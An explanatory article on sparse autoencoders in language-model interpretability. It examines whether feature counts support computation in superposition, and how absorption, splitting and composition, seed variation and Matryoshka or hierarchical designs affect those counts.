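# Matryoshka and hierarchical sparse autoencoders as controls on artifactual feature counts

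## Feature counts as evidence for computation in superposition

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. People who study how language models work use the method because many dictionary entries have a recognisable meaning. For example, one might be active on Arabic text and another on computer code. The dictionary usually has far more entries than the layer has neurons, and researchers often cite this excess as evidence for superposition, the idea that a network represents more variables in a layer than the layer has dimensions.

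The excess may also come from autoencoder training, which favours describing each input with few dictionary entries. A large dictionary of narrow, overlapping entries can shorten these descriptions without matching anything the network represents. Researchers have tried to reduce such distortions with Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and hierarchical autoencoders, which arrange entries as parents and children. Comparing their feature counts with those of ordinary autoencoders is a way to find out how much of the excess reflects features the network represents.

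### Features, directions and superposition

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which its layers then update in turn. The numbers at a given point in the network are called its activations there. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, researchers mostly look at activations in the residual stream and the MLP layers. The residual stream is the running vector to which every layer adds its output. An MLP layer is a set of neurons that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and apply a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

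Single neurons make poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers commonly look instead for directions, which are patterns across all the neurons. A feature is a variable that the network itself represents. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction, and that the length of the activation vector along that direction gives the feature's strength. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a vision model, where adding the vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball gives a vector close to the one for a picture of both.

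A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes the superposition hypothesis that networks use these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Reading off one feature then also picks up a little of every feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference is low when features are sparse, so that only a few are active on any one input.

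*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case of superposition. Two independent features are each 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, and the network stores only their difference. A decoder that interprets a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second is right whenever at most one feature is on. When both are on, they cancel and the decoder detects neither, but this happens with probability *p*². At *p* = 0.01, that is one input in ten thousand, and the decoder recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear decoder recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

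The number of features a space can hold grows very fast with its dimension. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that, for typical inputs, the required number of dimensions grows with the number of simultaneously active features times the logarithm of the total number of features. With random directions, no noise, 20 active features, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 3,060 dimensions for a million features and only about 12% higher for ten million. A guarantee that covers every possible combination of active features requires more dimensions, growing roughly with the square of the number active. Theory can therefore hardly rule out a feature count as too high, and measurement has to determine whether a particular count is right.

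Neurons with mixed responses are not conclusive evidence of superposition either. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, offer superposition as one hypothesised cause of such neurons, but there are others. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the directions remain perpendicular.

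### Representing and computing

Everything so far concerns how features are stored. A layer can represent "this text is French" and "this text is legal" just by receiving both features and passing them on unchanged. To compute a new variable from them, such as "this is a French legal text", it needs a nonlinear function. Computation in superposition means that a layer computes more such functions than it has neurons, by using each neuron in many of them.

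Storing features and computing them have very different limits. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit about networks in which each output is the AND of two particular inputs. A layer of width *m* can store exponentially many features in *m* if only a bounded number are active at once. But a network of fixed depth and precision that can be configured to compute any list of ANDs from a given family can compute only on the order of *m*²/log *m* outputs. This limit applies to the whole family of tasks, and a single specialised function may need a smaller network. Still, it can be a very strong claim that a network computes a given number of features, even when storing that many would be unremarkable.

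### The sparse autoencoder

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries. The autoencoder has $M$ learned units, its latents, and $M$ is the dictionary width, which the experimenter chooses before training. An encoder gives each latent a value, and a decoder adds up the latents' directions $d_i$, weighted by those values, to get an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, d_i$$

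In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises the average of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\,\|d_i\|_2$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss. The right-hand term penalizes latent activity, with weight $\lambda$. The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more latents than dimensions can write the same vector as a sum of its directions in infinitely many ways, and sparsity selects one. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Later designs control it more directly. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input, BatchTopK fixes the average over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a firing threshold for each latent. All of these count as standard sparse autoencoders here, since each has one reconstruction loss over the whole dictionary.

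Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents, respectively, never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents.

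The autoencoder's loss does not depend on what the network later does with $x$, so the autoencoder could do equally well with directions that the network never uses. A count of latents can therefore be too high, and the dispute has mostly been about this kind of error. The count could also be too low. The encoder applies one linear map to the vector and then a threshold, whereas Vompa argues that a transformer can in principle read its own activations by a more powerful, iterative procedure, in which case it could hold features that a standard autoencoder misses.

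A latent is a unit of the autoencoder. Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that they match features of the network, when that is in question.

### The argument from counts

Bricken and colleagues decomposed a 512-neuron MLP layer in a one-layer transformer, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They chose wide dictionaries because they believed that the layer represents more features than it has neurons and can "correspondingly do more useful non-linear work". This was their motivating hypothesis, but Anthropic's short summary of the work, *Towards monosemanticity*, leads with the count of more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons. An argument from this count to computation in superposition requires four steps.

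1. A dictionary trained on a layer contains more interpretable latents than the layer has neurons.
2. Each of these latents is a distinct variable of the network.
3. The layer computes these variables, rather than passing them on.
4. So the layer computes in superposition.

Premise 1 is the easiest to grant. Bricken and colleagues studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely and argued, based on inspection by people and a language model, that the typical latent is interpretable. Replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's output preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, measured by loss. However, Shi and colleagues report a later experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good interpretability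 score is therefore weak evidence that training has found anything in particular.

The problems start with premise 2, as the Arabic script latent in that same dictionary shows. By most tests it is an excellent latent. Arabic text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. Removing it makes the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron does the same job, and a very similar latent turned up in a second transformer trained from a different random start (the two correlate at 0.91). Yet it did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", and in exactly those places another latent specific to Arabic script fired instead. We can't tell from these tests whether the network has two Arabic variables there or one that the autoencoder has divided. Even the recurrence across models is ambiguous, because Bricken and colleagues mention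 that the same training procedure applied to similar activations might well produce the same artifact twice.

The ambiguity grows with the size of the dictionary. With 512 latents there was one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 there were three, and with 16,384 many more. In a still wider dictionary, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the network really has large clusters of very similar features, which small dictionaries can only summarise. One of the three base64 latents gives this some support. It fires mostly on digits and lowers the predicted probability that another digit comes next, which is correct given how the tokenizer groups digits, so the split follows a distinction that affects the model's predictions. But a network with one variable for base64 and another for digits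 could make the same prediction, and the latent for "digit in base64" would then be a combination of those two features rather than a third feature.

This is the artifact objection. Its forms include splitting (one general latent gives way to several narrow ones), absorption (a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases) and composition (one latent stands for a conjunction of independent features). Every form is an objection to premise 2. Someone who raises it accepts that the latents exist and are interpretable, but denies that one can count the network's variables by counting latents. The Gemma Scope team made the same point about its release, a large public collection of autoencoders, saying that many of the latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

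### What the computation premise needs

Even if every latent matched a distinct feature, premise 3, that the layer computes these features, would still be an open question. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet describe the residual stream, which carries whatever all the earlier layers have written into it, so a feature count there is weak evidence of what any one layer computed. Activations inside an MLP layer are better evidence, but a ReLU neuron whose input stays positive outputs that input unchanged, so the layer can pass on a feature without computing it.

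Bricken and colleagues also gave causal evidence. They removed latents, and they fixed single latents at high values and found that the generated text changed in the expected way. They also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. It gave many latents for single tokens and others that they could make little sense of, so the richer latents must depend partly on what the model learned. All this is good evidence that later parts of the network respond to the latents, but it doesn't show where the variables were computed. Hänni and colleagues, whose result Shi and colleagues review, showed that suitable random one-layer MLPs already make the AND of every pair of input features linearly readable. A nonlinear function of the inputs can therefore be present in a layer's activations even though training never built it and nothing downstream depends on it.

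Studies of a toy task disagreed over whether networks trained on it compute in superposition, and feature counts could not settle the question, even with the features known in advance, because every version had 100 features and 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 sparse inputs. It beat a baseline that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the others, and they took this as a sign that the network computes more functions than it has neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat et al., 2026) showed that the set-up had also added a linear mixture of the inputs to the target, and that the advantage disappeared without it. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) then trained a network on the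 task without the mixture, penalising the fourth power of the error instead of its square. This network learned all 100 functions about equally well, and each feature used 5 to 7 of the neurons. When one feature's activation pattern was transplanted onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair tested.

Such evidence is only beginning to appear for language models. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites perturbation experiments, again by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, that point to feature-specific error correction in large models. Some theoretical constructions of computation in superposition rely on this mechanism. Decomposing the weights is a more direct approach. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that autoencoders and related methods describe a network with functions of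 a different form from its own, which makes it hard to connect the description to the parameters that do the computing. Their method splits each weight matrix of a four-layer language model into simple pieces. The aim is that any input needs only a few pieces, and that removing any combination of the others leaves the output unchanged.

Shi and colleagues used 38,912 pieces. In further runs with between half and four times that number, they report that the number of pieces actually in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000. A count of latents should ideally be this stable, but this is not yet a count of computed features. It covers pieces from all the weight matrices together, and a deliberate search still finds combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal drastically changes the output.

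### Better autoencoders as controls

Matryoshka and hierarchical autoencoders are built to lack a distortion suspected in standard autoencoders, so they serve as controls when their feature counts are compared with a standard autoencoder's on the same network. The shuffled-weights experiment was a different kind of control, which kept the autoencoder and changed the network. Since Matryoshka and hierarchical autoencoders are also dictionaries of activations, they bear on premise 2 but not on premise 3. If a Matryoshka autoencoder gave exactly the same count as a standard one, that would strengthen the case that the latents are distinct variables, but it would not be evidence about whether the layer computes them.

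Shi and colleagues note that the researcher imposes the nested hierarchy in a Matryoshka autoencoder, which might distort the feature count for a network whose features have no such order. A lower count could then mean either that the standard autoencoder had inflated the number or that the Matryoshka autoencoder had suppressed real features.

The first question is whether the feature count stays stable as the dictionary grows. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the number of live latents increased about elevenfold while the width increased 32-fold, and a number that depends so heavily on the experimenter's choice of width cannot be read as a property of the model. The second question is whether different architectures, applied to the same layer, imply the same degree of superposition. Neither answer settles the other, because two designs could each level off at a different count, or could agree closely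 at every width while both counts kept growing.

How much the answers matter depends on the claim. With 4,096 latents for 512 neurons, the layer has more variables than neurons unless at least seven eighths of the latents are redundant. A claim about the degree of superposition is more sensitive, because every redundant latent changes the ratio of variables to neurons.

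## How splitting, absorption and composition change a count

Splitting, absorption and composition all arise because an autoencoder can use one latent to represent two features that are active together. This latent points along the sum of the two features. It reconstructs the input as well as two latents, one for each feature, and is sparser under any of the usual sparsity rules. The effect on a feature count depends on which features occur together and how many latents the dictionary has. The count can be too high, too low or exactly right, and even when it is right, latents can point in the wrong directions.

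The overlap between latents is therefore worth tracking as well as their number. Researchers measure overlap by the cosine similarity of two latents' decoder directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

### Absorption

Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to hierarchies among features. In a hierarchy, one feature (the child) is active only when another (the parent) is. For example, "this is the word *short*" is a child of "this word starts with S".

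Suppose a network has one parent and three children, with perpendicular directions $f_0, f_1, f_2, f_3$ of length 1. At most one child is active at a time, and the parent sometimes occurs alone. A faithful dictionary contains these four directions and needs two latents, each with the value 1, for the input $f_0 + f_1$. An absorbed dictionary contains

$$d_0 = f_0, \qquad d_i = \frac{f_0 + f_i}{\sqrt{2}} \quad (i = 1, 2, 3)$$

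and needs only $d_1$ for that input, with the value $\sqrt{2}$. The number of active latents falls from 2 to 1, and the sum of their values, which the original sparsity penalty charges for, falls from 2 to 1.41. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so the absorbed dictionary has the lower loss. Its parent latent fires only when no child is present.

Both dictionaries have four latents, so the count is right, but the overlaps are wrong. Each child latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent latent and 0.5 with the other child latents, whereas the true cosines are all 0. Someone who inferred superposition from overlapping directions would wrongly find it in this network, which stores four features in four dimensions without interference.

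Chanin and colleagues tested a parent feature with one child feature. Their 50-dimensional inputs contained four perpendicular features, and the autoencoder had four latents. When the features were independent, it recovered all four perfectly. They then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, while keeping feature 1's overall rate at 5%. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became a mixture of the two features' directions. The autoencoder still recovered the two features outside the hierarchy perfectly.

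They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent reads the direction $f_0 - \delta f_1$ and writes $f_0$, while the child latent reads $f_1$ and writes $f_1 + \delta f_0$. On the input $f_0 + f_1$ the parent latent has the value $1 - \delta$ and the child latent has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

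$$(1-\delta)\,f_0 + (f_1 + \delta f_0) = f_0 + f_1$$

for every $\delta$. The expected sum of the two values is $p_{\text{both}}(2-\delta) + p_{\text{parent alone}}$, where the $p$'s are the probabilities of the two kinds of input. This falls as $\delta$ rises, provided that the child ever occurs. The child's decoder direction also gets longer as $\delta$ rises, and this version of the penalty doesn't charge for length. Weighting each value by the length of its decoder direction, as in the loss for the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders, replaces $2-\delta$ with $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. That expression still falls, but only from 2 to 1.41. The proof compares dictionaries within one family and so doesn't establish that full absorption is the best solution overall.

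TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders don't penalize the latents' values, but they limit how many latents can be active. If absorption lets the autoencoder use one fewer active latent for one feature, it can use another latent to reduce the error on a different feature. With twelve features and a limit of two active latents, Chanin and colleagues found the same clear pattern in a BatchTopK autoencoder.

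Absorption can also be partial. If the parent's strength varies, a child latent that writes a fixed amount of the parent direction can't match the variation, so the parent latent fires weakly to make up the difference. In one experiment, the parent latent was 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, and it switched off when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. In another, where the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent was 0.67. If the decoder directions have length 1, these values imply cosines of roughly 0.6 and 0.3 between the parent and child latents. The false overlap therefore shrinks as the hierarchy gets looser, but the count stays at four.

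The pattern is easy to find in language models. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders of increasing width to a small language model trained on children's stories. The autoencoder with 300 latents had one that fired consistently on female words such as "she" and "girl" and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

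### Splitting

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents replace one general latent as the dictionary grows. In an example from Bussmann and colleagues, separate latents for commas, periods and question marks replace a single punctuation latent.

The four directions above show how this differs from absorption. Let $f_0$ be "punctuation" and let the three children be the only three punctuation marks in the text, so that the parent never occurs alone. Once each mark has a latent along $f_0 + f_i$, a general punctuation latent would not help on any input. Three latents remain, each with a cosine of 0.5 with the other two.

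The split dictionary has three punctuation latents where a narrower one had one, and whether three is too many depends on what the network represents. If the network uses only the general variable, two of the latents are extra. If it has the general variable and all three specific ones, the true count is four and the split dictionary is missing one. Bussmann and colleagues worry about this second case, because the network may well use the "punctuation mark" direction, but the dictionary then has it only as a component shared by the specific latents. If the network has three overlapping features and no general one, which is closer to the conjecture in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the count is correct. The activations can't distinguish these cases, because every input in the example is one of three vectors, $f_0 + f_1$, $f_0 + f_2$ or $f_0 + f_3$, which fit all three.

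The overlap grows when the narrow cases differ only slightly. If each child contributes $\alpha f_i$ instead of $f_i$, the cosine between two split latents is $1/(1+\alpha^2)$, which is 0.92 for $\alpha = 0.3$. Bricken and colleagues plotted three of their dictionaries together and saw clusters of this kind, in which latents for similar contexts had small angles between them.

Some splits follow distinctions nobody had thought to look for. One of the three base64 latents mentioned earlier fired by no obvious rule. Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings on which it fired most strongly and found that they contained ordinary ASCII text, unlike the strongest examples for the other two. Such a latent is not an artifact just because it appeared by splitting. They also found that several latents at one width can both split and merge on the way to the next, so a count can't be corrected just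 by grouping each narrow latent under a single broader one. Splitting may still account for much of the growth in a count. Leask and colleagues, cited by Bussmann and colleagues, found that only about a third of the latents in a doubled dictionary represented new concepts.

### Composition

Feature composition occurs when one latent represents a conjunction of independent features, such as "red triangle". These features don't form a hierarchy, because neither being red nor being a triangle implies the other.

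A seven-dimensional layer might store three colours and four shapes along seven perpendicular directions, with one colour and one shape present in every input. The faithful dictionary has seven latents, two of which are active on each input. A dictionary of colour-shape conjunctions needs only one active latent per input, but it can have up to twelve latents, one for each combination. Counting all twelve as features gives 12/7, or about 1.7, features per dimension, when the true figure is 1. Each conjunction latent has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the five others that share its colour or shape.

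Composition can inflate a count more than splitting or absorption can. Splitting a general latent into $c$ narrow ones adds $c-1$ latents, whereas composing a set of $a$ features with a set of $b$ features turns $a+b$ latents into as many as $ab$. Ten colours and ten shapes give 20 features but 100 conjunctions. The dictionary must be wide enough to hold these conjunctions, however. An autoencoder with seven latents cannot give each of twelve conjunctions its own latent, so part of the apparent superposition in this example would come from the experimenter's choice of width.

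Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the smallest case, with two sets of two features each. They trained a tiny network to store the four features in two dimensions, then trained autoencoders on its activations. Across the learning rates and sparsity penalties they tried, the autoencoders mostly learned the four pairs that combine one feature from each set. They grant that pairs may be the more natural description when the two features in a pair always have matching strengths, but the autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly when the strengths were independent. Showing single features on 75% of inputs only sometimes helped the autoencoders learn the individual features.

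Two sets of two features give four pairs, the same as the number of features, so the count was right. The overlaps were right too, because in two dimensions the four pair directions are the four feature directions rotated by 45 degrees. Neither the count nor the overlaps would therefore have revealed the distortion. Adding a penalty on cosine similarity to the training loss did not help either, presumably for the same reason. Anders and colleagues expect composition to fade in larger sets, where each pair is rare and a latent reserved for it would seldom fire. They had not tested this, and the figure of twelve in the colour example is a maximum.

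| Example | Features in the network | Latents | Highest cosine of each latent with another (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption: a parent and three children | 4 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Splitting: punctuation and three marks | 4 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Composition: three colours and four shapes | 7 | up to 12 | 0.50 |

The last column is close to a commonly used measure. Bussmann and colleagues find each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent, average these over the dictionary, and treat a high average as a sign of composition. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same measure under the name "composition". In these examples, however, absorption gives a higher value than composition does, so the measure can detect that latents share directions, but identifying the cause requires other evidence.

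### The first-letter task

To detect these effects in a language model, researchers need a feature whose presence they can establish without the autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word, which is easy to label and has many child features, because each specific word implies its first letter.

They gave Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, a few words with their first letters and then a new word, for which it had to supply the first letter. The model is good at this task. They recorded the residual stream at the new word and, for each letter, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights define a direction in activation space. They trained the probes on 80% of the words and made all measurements on the remaining 20%. If the probe detects the initial S in a word but the "starts with S" latent does not activate, the information is present in the activations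 and the latent has failed to capture it.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, but setting a latent to zero shows whether that latent affects the model's output. In an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents on layer 3, one latent looked like a good detector for words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short", and a latent for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's cosine with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero made the model much less confident that "short" starts with S, but had no significant effect when the S direction was first removed from the latent.

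They measure splitting with probes that use only the $k$ best latents for a letter. They increase $k$ by one at a time and measure the probe's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it detects). If the next latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as a further split. For the letter L, one autoencoder had a latent for lowercase and another for uppercase, and adding the second raised F1 by about 0.08.

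The absorption rate then takes the latents that passed this test as the letter's main latents:

1. Find the words on which all the main latents are silent although the full probe gets the letter right.
2. For each word, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if each active latent were zero.
3. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the runner-up by at least 1.0, in units of the model's output scores.
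4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the full probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they report that a range of values around each would work about equally well.

They applied these tests to the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a wide range of L0. They also trained a smaller number of their own on early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, using the original sparsity penalty and, for Llama, TopK as well. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested. It was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0, with no clear pattern across layers. Splitting was also more common at lower L0. At low L0, letter latents tended to be right when they fired but missed many words, while at high L0 they tended to catch most of the right words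 but also fired on many wrong ones.

The splitting measure can correct a feature count locally, because a letter with two main latents adds two to the count where a single variable might be enough. The absorption rate can't be used this way, since a latent for "short" may represent a real feature of the network and only point partly in the wrong direction. The rate is better read as a warning about overlap. Both measures cover only 26 of the layer's features, which number in the thousands.

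### Later changes to the measurements

Chanin and colleagues regarded their absorption rate as an underestimate because it misses cases where several latents share the absorption or the main latent still fires weakly. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has moved the first-letter information from the word to the position where it will give its answer, so removing a latent at the word has little effect.

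Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for autoencoders, revised the measure along lines that Chanin and colleagues had suggested. They dropped the zeroing experiments and asked instead how much of the probe direction $p$ each latent contributes. For words on which the main latents account for less of $p$ than the activation contains, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p \;+\; \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

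where $a_i$ is a latent's value, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and "abs" is the set of other latents that contribute positively. The overall score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. The two measures can disagree completely. In the toy experiment with the parent latent at 0.22, the child latent supplies the other 0.78 of the parent direction. The revised score for that input is 0.78, while the original rate counts it as no absorption because the parent latent fired.

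The revised measure works at every layer, but it no longer provides evidence that the absorbing latent affects the model's behaviour. The published settings also omit the minimum cosine and don't limit the number of absorbing latents, so small accidental overlaps with the probe direction can add to the score. A dictionary of features in real superposition would have many such overlaps.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that absorption increases with width. They trained autoencoders with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and absorption got worse with width in all six standard designs, but only slightly worse in the Matryoshka design. Every autoencoder saw the same amount of training data, so the widest ones may have been further from fully trained. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also reports more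 absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, with an exception for ReLU autoencoders with an L0 below about 50. In those, the best latents for a letter fired on only 9 to 70% of its words, and no other latent absorbed the rest. Gaps in a latent's firing therefore do not establish absorption alone, since the autoencoder may have failed to learn the feature.

Later papers use the same task with different details. *Tree SAE* counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) excludes letters whose probe scores 0.6 or less and adds a version of the test for families of concepts. These differences make scores hard to compare directly across papers, but they don't affect comparisons within one paper.

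"Absorption" has also acquired another meaning, with a different effect on a count. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word for the collapse of a family of features into a single latent for what they have in common, as when latents for apple, banana and pear give way to one for fruit. In their model, each child direction is a shared direction plus $\alpha$ times a perpendicular direction of its own. If $k$ children are active and each active latent costs $\lambda$, separate latents reconstruct the input perfectly at a cost of $\lambda k$. One shared latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

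$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$ and two active children, the threshold is 0.5. If only one child is ever active, collapse never pays.

Zhang and colleagues computed both costs directly on synthetic data, and the switch came within 15% of the point the formula predicted in all 30 settings. Trained TopK autoencoders came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a shared latent alongside latents for the individual children, a mixture the formula does not cover. When a family collapses completely, several features become one latent and the count is too low, whereas absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it can leave the count unchanged.

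## What makes a count stable, and whether a true count exists

The term "feature count" covers four numbers that can differ widely for the same layer. The largest is the dictionary width, which the experimenter chooses, so it carries no information about the network. The number of live latents excludes those that never fire on the evaluation data. It depends partly on the network, but also on how many latents came into use during training and how much text the researchers checked. A latent that fires once in a hundred million tokens will probably look dead on a sample of ten million.

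A stricter method is to match latents across several dictionaries, then either count near-duplicates once or count only the latents that recur. The strictest count is the number of features a dictionary recovers from a list of known ones. The argument for superposition depends on this number, but measuring it requires synthetic data, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model.

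Matching latents requires a threshold, and researchers usually treat two latents as the same if their decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.7, meaning an angle of at most about 46 degrees. The earlier example of absorption shows how crude this test can be. The parent latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the three child latents, which have cosines of 0.5 with one another. If a researcher goes through the four latents in order and drops any that matches one already kept, one latent remains if the parent comes first, and three remain otherwise. The true count is four, so the count was correct before the researcher removed duplicates.

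### The growth exponent

If a count rises from $N_1$ to $N_2$ while the dictionary width rises from $M_1$ to $M_2$, its growth exponent is

$$\frac{\log(N_2/N_1)}{\log(M_2/M_1)}.$$

An exponent of 0 means the count did not change, and 1 means it grew in proportion to the width. For example, if a count rises from 3,000 to 3,600 while the width rises from 16,000 to 64,000, the exponent is log 1.2 / log 4 = 0.13. At that rate, doubling the width adds about 10% to the count, and doubling the count would take a dictionary almost 200 times as wide.

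For the live latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the exponent is about 0.70 both between 1 and 4 million latents and between 4 and 34 million, so the count shows no sign of levelling off. However, an exponent only describes the range of widths measured, and it can mislead if L0 changes with width or if the wider dictionaries were undertrained.

### Stability across seeds and sparsity

A count may also change with the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used different seeds to train two autoencoders on the same data in the same order. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They paired latents across the two autoencoders to maximize the overall similarity of their directions. They counted a latent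 as shared if its encoder and decoder directions gave the same partner, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each on Llama 3 8B.

With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in any one dictionary still had no counterpart in the other eight. Pooling the nine dictionaries would therefore give roughly 100,000 latents that appear in only one dictionary, three times as many latents as any single dictionary contains. All nine could still have nearly the same number of live latents, so a count can be stable across seeds even when many of the latents counted differ.

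In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual latents recur across autoencoders. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other autoencoders and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

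The number of stable latents still depends on the width the experimenter chooses, even if each one reappears in almost every run at a given width. On one GPT-2 layer, the stable share hardly changed with width, at 44.7% for 16,384 latents, 44.0% for 32,768 and 43.2% for 65,536. The number of stable latents therefore rose from about 7,300 to 14,400 and then 28,300, a growth exponent of 0.98 relative to width. Across the nine combinations of model and layer that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, the exponent from the narrowest to the widest dictionary ranges from 0.65 to 1.30. It exceeds 1 where the stable share rose with width.

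The number of stable latents also depends on sparsity. On GPT-2's layer 7, with the width fixed at 16,384, raising the number of active latents per input from 32 to 80 reduced the number of stable latents from about 10,100 to 8,200, while reconstruction improved from 86% to 90% of the variance. Paulo and Belrose likewise found less overlap between seeds when more latents were active.

### Stable but wrong

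Principal component analysis (PCA) shows that a perfectly stable count can be worthless. PCA describes a set of activation vectors with perpendicular directions, ordered by how much variance they explain. In *n* dimensions it never finds more than *n* directions. Counting features this way would give the same number on every run and would never reveal superposition, even in a network that used it. A constant error is just as hard to notice. If an autoencoder gave every feature exactly two latents at every width, the growth exponent would be correct, but the ratio of features to dimensions would be twice the true value.

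Standard autoencoders raise a similar worry, because their sparsity penalty may lead every run to the same distorted solution. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, ReLU autoencoders with the original sparsity penalty were the most stable. At an L0 of 62, 81% of their latents were stable and 0.3% were unstable. But the autoencoders explained 83% of the variance, against 89% for a TopK autoencoder with 64 active latents. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in autoencoders with the original penalty. Bricken and colleagues had the same worry about distortion when the same latent appeared in two different transformers.

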